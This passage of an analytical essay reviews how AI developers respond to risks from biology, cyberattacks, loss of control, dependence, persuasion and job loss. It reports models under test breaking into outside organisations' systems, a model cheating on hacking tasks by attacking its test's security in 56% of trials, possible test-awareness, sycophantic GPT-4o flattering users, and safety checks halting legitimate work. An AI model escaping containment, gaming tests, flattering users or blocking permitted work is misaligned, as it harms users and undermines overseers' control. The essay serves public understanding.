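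Laboratory experiments have given the sceptics some support. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped, as it reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). But even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which the company took to suggest that hand skills may be less of a barrier than sceptics suppose. Eight people are too few to give much confidence in either interpretation. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 novices working for up to eight weeks on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Those with AI models did about 1.4 times as well, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or more than doubled success.

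The effect is much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Models clearly help with the intellectual part of the work, and the dispute is over how large that part is. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to a laboratory, and that virologists don't generally consider hand skills the main obstacle. They conclude that the evidence doesn't strongly show models can enable an amateur to make a weapon, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in turning on ASL-3 because nobody could rule out that possibility.

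That conclusion is sound, mainly because the drawbacks of the filters are now so small. Anthropic itself puts AI-assisted biological attack among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". If the filters use about 1% more computing power and inconvenience a small number of biologists, even a small chance of preventing a pandemic justifies them. The same reasoning wouldn't justify halting all work on new models, which would have far greater drawbacks. A sceptic could accept the filters and still think that developers talk about biology too much.

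### Mythos Preview goes to the defenders first

The evidence on cyberattacks is easier to check, because a method of breaking into a program either works or fails. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious security flaws. The software developer Simon Willison writes that these included some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

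Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected companies that could look for flaws in their own products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic monitors these partners for misuse but doesn't block their requests, because a filter that stopped attackers would also stop defenders doing the same work.

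Anthropic said its safety framework hadn't required the restriction. The company relied on its own judgement rather than the framework's thresholds, and could have decided otherwise without breaking a promise. Willison, who has no stake in the decision, thought the restriction was necessary because other models would soon have similar abilities and the industry needed time to prepare.

The cost was mostly lost sales, plus $100 million in free use for the partners, according to the website mythos.one. On 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a successor on general sale as Claude Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. By September the company was describing the current pair as one model with two sets of safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

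Defenders therefore had a head start of roughly two months. Mythos Preview found enough flaws to give them plenty to do, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and customers install the fix. The value of the head start depends on how many fixes were installed before attackers had a comparable model, which the count of discovered flaws doesn't measure.

### Astra reaches Critical

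OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, and its framework did apply. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public only that summer. While working through these, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it worked out how to take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and how to give an ordinary user's account full control of a well-protected operating system.

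To keep attackers from using these abilities, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also has filters that back up the model's refusals, and it applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky. It at first opened the most advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for people doing defensive work.

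OpenAI warned customers that its safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but if a company has built Astra into its own software, the task may simply stop.

OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk" for release only 25 days after the first warning. That is quick for such a capable model, though the company had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first released a model rated High. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. It had also promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing. Their involvement matters because the 91.5% result covers only the attacks OpenAI thought to try.

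### When there is no attacker

Filters and access limits work because a person who wants to misuse a model has to go through the developer to reach it. They protect much less against a model that causes harm on its own, which can happen before it has any customers. In the summer of 2026, models under test at several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, got into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI responded by slowing its training.

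OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. It held back larger training runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If those models need 100 computers, monitoring needs another 20, or a sixth of the total. The share is smaller if OpenAI also runs work it doesn't monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstated the amount slightly when it likened monitoring to devoting a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. The 20% is still far more than the 1%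 that Anthropic's newer filters add. OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that it wouldn't pass the expense of monitoring directly to customers.

The best evidence that the extra work helped comes from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. The difference is too large to be chance, but Astra could also have avoided cheating because it recognised the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it believed nobody was checking.

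OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date but still extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model. The monitoring can stop a task if Astra seems to be doing something unauthorised. It covers all the work Astra does with software tools and takes significant computing power, according to *Exstill*. OpenAI wants later models to behave well enough that they never trigger it.

Fear of misuse has mostly led to filters and access limits, and fear of losing control to limits on training. Monitoring customers' tasks in this way complicates that pattern, because a fear about control led to something much like a filter on a finished product. The monitoring also concerns how the model tends to behave, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework mostly describe what a model is able to do. A filter against misuse can concentrate on a few dangerous subjects, but a tendency to overstep instructions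 is harder to filter because it can appear in any kind of task, including those that paying customers want done.

### Three steps towards a slower frontier

OpenAI's pause affected one company for a few weeks. The plan that Amodei published on 12 September 2026 would slow down the whole industry. By pacing, he means that companies should take long enough to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. They would go on training models in the meantime. Amodei sets out three steps:

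1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from outside, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
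3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. An embedded evaluator could check whether a company had really stopped a training run, which the public now has to take on trust. Limits on speed come only in the second step. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

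Altman endorsed the plan but, like Amodei, named no speed limit that his company would observe alone. OpenAI had nonetheless just paused its own training for two weeks without any agreement from rivals, while Anthropic, as Berkowitz notes, has gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone is worthwhile. Two weeks is a short delay, however. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and it is much harder to imagine a company accepting even a one-year delay while its competitors carry on.

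Some critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for a halt to open models and for concentrating power in Anthropic. The danger itself is also open to doubt, since the Hugging Face incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei acknowledges both facts about the incident, but bases his argument on what a more capable swarm could do within six to twelve months.

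The past year's progress in hacking makes a more capable swarm believable. The date is more of a guess and will be hard to check afterwards. If September 2027 arrives without a disaster, Amodei can credit the pauses and better training, while his critics can say the threat was never so close. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see how often models still tried to break out and how far they got.

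## Safeguards for users and public debate

Filters designed to catch attackers don't help a user who breaks no rules but gradually comes to prefer a chatbot to her friends, or a voter whose opinion shifts after a friendly ten-minute argument with one. Developers can still do more about emotional dependence and mass persuasion than about lost jobs, because both arise in conversation and developers decide how their models talk. The main difficulty is measuring these harms well enough to know when a product is unsafe.

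### Who grows attached to a chatbot

Some of the best evidence on dependence comes from a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to analyse more than 3 million real conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier answered one question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Most users showed few signs of emotional use. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

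*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other half of the project, a randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

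At the end of the trial, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and showed more signs of compulsive use. Time spent was most strongly linked to emotional dependence, although average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

These results don't establish that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. In addition, more than 60% of the 2,539 people who joined didn't finish the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

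After adjusting for time spent, the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text. But people talked to that voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and the adjustment leaves out any harm the voice could do by keeping them talking. Long use was more strongly associated with dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own, so a ban on romantic conversation would miss some of the people at risk.

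### The update OpenAI took back

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, with a single default personality.

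OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers for several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. This is a small, real example of Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure.

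Before the launch, some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI trusted those results and released the model. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

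OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions to go on. That is a lower standard of proof than the measurability criterion in its Preparedness Framework. If the company can hold back a model because experienced testers dislike how it talks, the lack of precise measurement is a weaker excuse for having no rule about slow harms.

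### Tests for attachment and a version for teenagers

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users. If the rate has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people show these signs each week, though OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change.

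According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test checks whether a model writes anything that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment forbid. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians also judged that it gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. The replies seem to have improved, but the test measures only what the model writes, and someone could get a perfect reply every time and still spend five hours a day with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later changes meant to help the model look beyond a single message and detect risk that builds up over time.

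The rules are stricter for teenagers. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. In this version, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promises reminders to take a break and, in some high-risk situations, alerts to parents who have linked their accounts. ChatGPT estimates a person's age from clues such as activity times and conversation topics, and moves likely minors to the teen version.

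In October Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, whose funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed:

- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.
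- The teen version missed more than one in four cases where it should have referred the user to crisis support.
- It still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The age estimate relies partly on how someone uses ChatGPT, so a tester's account may be harder to classify than a real teenager's. That doesn't explain why the system ignored a stated age. The missed alerts are more worrying, because a parent who expects a warning may watch less closely.

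### What a short argument can change

The evidence on persuasion comes from much larger experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

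Tailoring arguments to each person's weak spots, a common fear about AI, added less than half a point to its persuasiveness. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. A simple instruction to use facts and evidence had a larger effect, making models 27% more persuasive than an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible.

But many of the facts were wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI built to persuade as strongly as possible would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that developers could improve accuracy without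 making their models much less persuasive. An accurate, persuasive model would do less damage to public knowledge but would still give its owner influence.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI models with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models had the advantage because of the volume they produced, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. People were bad at noticing false claims, and whether they felt lied to had almost nothing to do with how much the persuader got wrong.

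The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation in spring is unlikely to decide many votes in autumn, though daily use of a chatbot could keep renewing the effect. Participants were also paid, and it is unclear how many voters would spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot without payment.

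### Rules, bans and labels

A developer's most direct tool is its rules for how a model behaves. OpenAI's rules, set out in its Model Spec, discourage sycophancy and tell the model to respect users' relationships with other people. Rules against manipulation are harder to write. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. The distinction is sensible, but the most effective method in the persuasion experiments was to pile up apparent facts, which looks much like rational persuasion.

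Usage policies govern what people do with a model. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects a user planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. These measures do little to help a user who is dependent on the model.

Developers search for accounts involved in covert political campaigns, ban them and publish reports on what they found. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five such influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and found no sign that its models had helped them reach a much larger audience. These reports are useful evidence of what propagandists try, but a company can count only the operations that used its own service and that its investigators caught. Operators can also avoid bans by running a downloadable model on their own computers. In the 2025 experiments, researchers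 made a small model of this kind as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by using a second model to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

Content provenance means recording where a picture, video or piece of text came from. A developer can attach a signed record to an image its model has made, or hide a watermark in it. These can help a newspaper check a photograph, but a screenshot removes the attached record and rewording can remove a watermark from text. Provenance may also do little against persuasion, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

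### Can a bad result stop a release?

Google DeepMind has the clearest written rule. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches the manipulation threshold needs a safety case, and the company can release it only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that helps with biological weapons. It argues against more burdensome measures because the harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself.

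Google DeepMind has already applied the rule to a release. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. The model stayed below the alert level that prompts a closer look, so the company cleared it for release.

It is hard to know how much that pass shows. Google DeepMind has tested manipulation in nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, asking models to influence choices such as those about investments and dietary supplements. King reports that success in one area did not predict success in another, so a reassuring result about investments would provide little evidence about elections. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that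 the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. Other developers have started testing too, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

At OpenAI the answer depends on which test a model fails:

| Test | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy, OpenAI | Yes, under the promise of May 2025, which sets no pass mark |
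| Emotional reliance, OpenAI | Perhaps, under the same promise, but the announcement of the test gives no consequence for failing |
| Under-18 tests, OpenAI | Unclear, since OpenAI promises to publish the results but announces no consequence |
| Manipulation, OpenAI | No fixed threshold; OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |
| Manipulation, Google DeepMind | Yes, unless the company accepts the remaining risk |

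OpenAI lists self-harm, eating disorders and violence among the areas its under-18 tests cover, but not emotional dependence, even though its rules for teenagers forbid the model to encourage it. The broader problem is that there is no pass mark. If the next model scored 80% on emotional reliance instead of 97%, OpenAI could hold it back or release it and promise an improvement. Nobody outside the company could show that either choice broke a rule.

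### A faulty product or a risk to society

One view is that these are ordinary product-safety problems. GPT-4o's sycophancy had a known maker and start date, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Medicines and cars also harm a small share of their many users, and people manage that harm with monitoring, warnings and recalls. By this reasoning, a flattering chatbot doesn't belong in the same category as a pandemic, which can't be stopped by withdrawing a product.

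The opposing view is that even a slight bias matters, because a billion people may talk to the same few models. The bias would push them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of thousands of newspapers and friends partly cancel out. Suppose a tenth of a country's 30 million voters discuss an election with a chatbot, and 2% of them switch from one party to the other as a result. Those 60,000 people would change the gap between the parties by 120,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. The true effect could be smaller, since moving two points on an opinion scale isn't the same as changing a vote, or larger if people return to the chatbot every day.

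The product-safety view suits dependence better, because signs of harm are concentrated among a small group of heavy users. The developer can find them, change the model and see whether they do better. But treating dependence as a product-safety problem doesn't justify waiting until after release to test for it. Regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale, and the 28-day study shows that a developer can run a trial of a chatbot too. A better trial would include a group without a chatbot and follow people for longer.

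Restoring an older model is less useful against persuasion, because it can't undo a vote that has already taken place. The measured effects of persuasion are still far from catastrophic, and most fade within months. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a more troubling possibility near the end of their 2026 study. Companies that build the most persuasive models could gain power by deciding which positions those models will argue for. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people who misuse its models, but a company that tilted its own model's arguments would be causing the harm itself while also deciding whether to release the model.

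## Job loss as a measured risk and a policy problem

Developers have responded to the fear of job loss mostly with statistics and proposals for governments, because job loss can result from a model being used as intended. When a translation agency gives its junior translators' work to a model, the developer has no fault to repair, as it would with a flattering chatbot, and no breach of usage policy for a filter to catch.

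Amodei separates job loss from the catastrophic risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he proposes letting the US government block a model that does badly in outside testing. This power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, so the government could not use it to block a model because of job loss.

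The distinction has a practical reason, which is that tests before release can't measure job loss. Anthropic (2026) points out in the economic policy framework it published alongside the essay that a company can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more output with the same people.

### What Claude's usage can reveal

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Software matches a sample of conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves, so a request to fix a program counts as a programmer's task. The software also sorts conversations by how much of the work people hand over to Claude. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if Claude does the task from a single instruction ("translate this document") or with a few rounds of correction. It calls the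 rest augmentation, where the person and Claude work together.

The balance between automation and augmentation depends heavily on the product. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its chat service, Claude.ai. By February 2026 augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations, PPC Land reports, and automation in the API data had dropped sharply. PPC Land attributes that drop to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows, so trends in the Index can reflect changes in classification as well as changes in how people use Claude.

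In the newest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) found that people writing a blog post or article in Claude's chat products typically took 13 rounds, while the typical session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. About two-thirds of the extra autonomy people gave Claude Code came from handing over more of the same tasks rather than from choosing different ones. More work may therefore become automated as customers move from chat to agents, even if their tasks stay the same. Claude wrote more in conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, but people also took about 1.5 times as many turns, so these conversations looked more like assistance.

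Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. Over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, so respondents' optimism is poor evidence of how a clerk will fare when an employer adopts Claude.

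The Index can't show what would have happened without Claude. People use Claude for translation about as often for personal reasons as for work, and the Index counts it as automation whether a tenant asks for a translation of a landlord's letter or an agency asks for one of a contract. The tenant would rarely have hired a translator, but the agency may have left a post unfilled. Anthropic also can't see how people use rival models or be sure of a user's occupation. It acknowledges that one company's data can't give the whole picture, and it wants governments to require AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers.

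### Three versions of 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, draws blood, charts vital signs and writes discharge instructions. AI might take over the charting, help with the instructions and leave the blood draws to the nurse. New tasks also appear, such as checking an AI's decisions about which patients to see first. If AI takes over tasks faster than new ones appear, an occupation needs fewer people, and those who leave have to look for work elsewhere. Unemployment then depends on how many people are looking at once and how long they take to find work.

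The results for 2030 come mainly from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model. The last two rows show total output multiplied by each group's share.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | About as important as the internet | Able to do half of knowledge work, though most such work still happens without it | More productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work |
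| US output, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Unemployment | Up by about 0.1 percentage points | Within the historical range | Nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Capital owners' total income | $13.8 trillion | $15.9 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in every scenario, so nearly all the extra output in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. Knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10%, while pay in other occupations rises. White-collar employment drops by about 4% in the substantial scenario and by more than 20% in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

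Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't say which future is more likely. When Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans about what they expected from AI, the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about 10% of people gave answers in line with the extreme one. These are opinions and don't make either outcome more probable.

Some outside economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The model leaves out government responses, recessions, highly capable robots and any AI catastrophe. It doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough idea of how losing a career harms a worker.

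### The missing beginners

The best-known evidence of harm so far concerns workers aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. They adjusted for shocks to each employer to avoid mistaking a company's bad year for an effect of AI. By September 2025, employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% in relative terms, while employment among experienced workers had held steady.

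Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the data to June 2026 and now prefer a simpler comparison, which ranks occupations by exposure and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

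By the newer method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% used an older method and are not directly comparable. The gap is still widening, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the whole period.

Two patterns suggest that AI plays a part. The declines appear mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusted for each employer's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. That weakens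 the kind of estimate behind the original 16%. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Chandar himself found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a separate 2025 study, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites. He used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the same survey to study the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu chose June, July and August because recent graduates' unemployment runs nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without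 degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

These results can all be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count graduates without work. A graduate who can't get a job as a junior analyst and works in a warehouse instead widens the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure without adding to unemployment. A household survey also includes few people of this age, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

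Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, measured how exposed occupations are to AI by looking at what people actually use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, TechInformed reports. According to State of AI, they did find a 14% fall in the rate at which young people started jobs in those occupations, but called it "barely statistically significant".

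France shows the same combination of slower hiring and stable total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

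The clearest accounts of how this happens come from employers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Ten companies hired more people, mainly to introduce the tools. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample, but many of them are behaving like the imaginary translation agency.

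Asking workers whether AI has cost them a job would miss most of the job loss, because workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised. In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3% said AI had cost them a job, while about 9% reported a promotion or other advancement they linked to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

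Anthropic has also studied its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. The entry-level share of technical hires has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). A growing company can hire a smaller share of entry-level staff without hiring fewer of them. Outside researchers also questioned Anthropic's motives for the study, because the company was about to sell shares, and because it sells AI agents and benefits from showing how much work they do.

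### Amodei's forecast so far

In June 2026, just over a year after Amodei forecast 10–20% unemployment and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, the US unemployment rate was 4.2%. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that July that he saw no significant impact on the labour market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. McCrory says there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes.

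Amodei allowed up to five years for his forecast to come true, so the deadline is May 2030. If the gap for young workers keeps widening by about four percentage points a year, it will reach roughly 35% by then. That is well short of the half he forecast, even though the comparison favours him, since much of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. But he expects the effect to speed up as the technology improves, so a straight-line projection isn't a fair test of his view.

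Only the extreme scenario reaches his unemployment range, and it barely does. His warning therefore depends on something like that scenario happening, which Anthropic's economists think would probably require both self-improving AI and fast adoption by employers. McCrory seems right about the labour market so far, and he concedes that self-improving AI could change that.

### Who would pay

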